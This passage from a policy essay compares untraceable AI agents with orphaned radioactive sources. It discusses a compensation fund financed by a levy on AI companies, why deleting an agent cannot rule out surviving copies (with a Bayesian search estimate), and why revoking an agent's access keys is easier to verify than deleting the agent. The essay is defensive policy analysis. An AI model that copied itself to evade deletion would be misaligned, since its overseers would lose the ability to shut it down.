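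That leaves an industry fund. In Britain, insurers pay into the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. AI companies could pay into a similar fund. A levy of 0.1% on $50 billion of annual revenue would raise $50 million, enough to pay 5,000 claims of $10,000 each, but only half of what a single incident at the bill's $100 million threshold would require.

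The levy would fall mainly on companies with paying customers, although untraceable agents may increasingly run on downloaded models. Victims would also have to show that an agent caused the damage, which is harder than showing that a car did. A generous fund could make operators careless, much as free collection gives owners of caesium a reason to wait. The fund could reduce that problem by reclaiming the money from operators who were identified later.

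Funds for recovering orphan sources are limited, which suggests starting with modest expectations. When GAO reviewed the NRC's grant for recovering them nationwide, it was capped at $150,000, less than the cost of disposing of one Category 2 caesium source. Texas officials said their state's fund might not cover a large source or several sources at once.

### Burial and deletion

An americium source stays radioactive for thousands of years after burial, but it is in a single, known place. An operator who deletes an agent can show at most that one set of files is gone. A copy may be running on another machine or stored in a backup.

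Searching can make a copy less likely without ruling it out. If investigators think there is a 20% chance that a copy exists, and their search would find 70% of copies, then finding nothing lowers the chance to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%.

Even under an order issued through the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would have to preserve the model as evidence. This is closer to locking a radioactive source in a store than to burying it, and the company would have to guard the files against theft for as long as it kept them.

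Cancelling an agent's access is easier to verify than deleting the agent. A bank can check that a cancelled key no longer authorises payments for any copy of the agent that relies on it, but it can't know whether every copy has been deleted.
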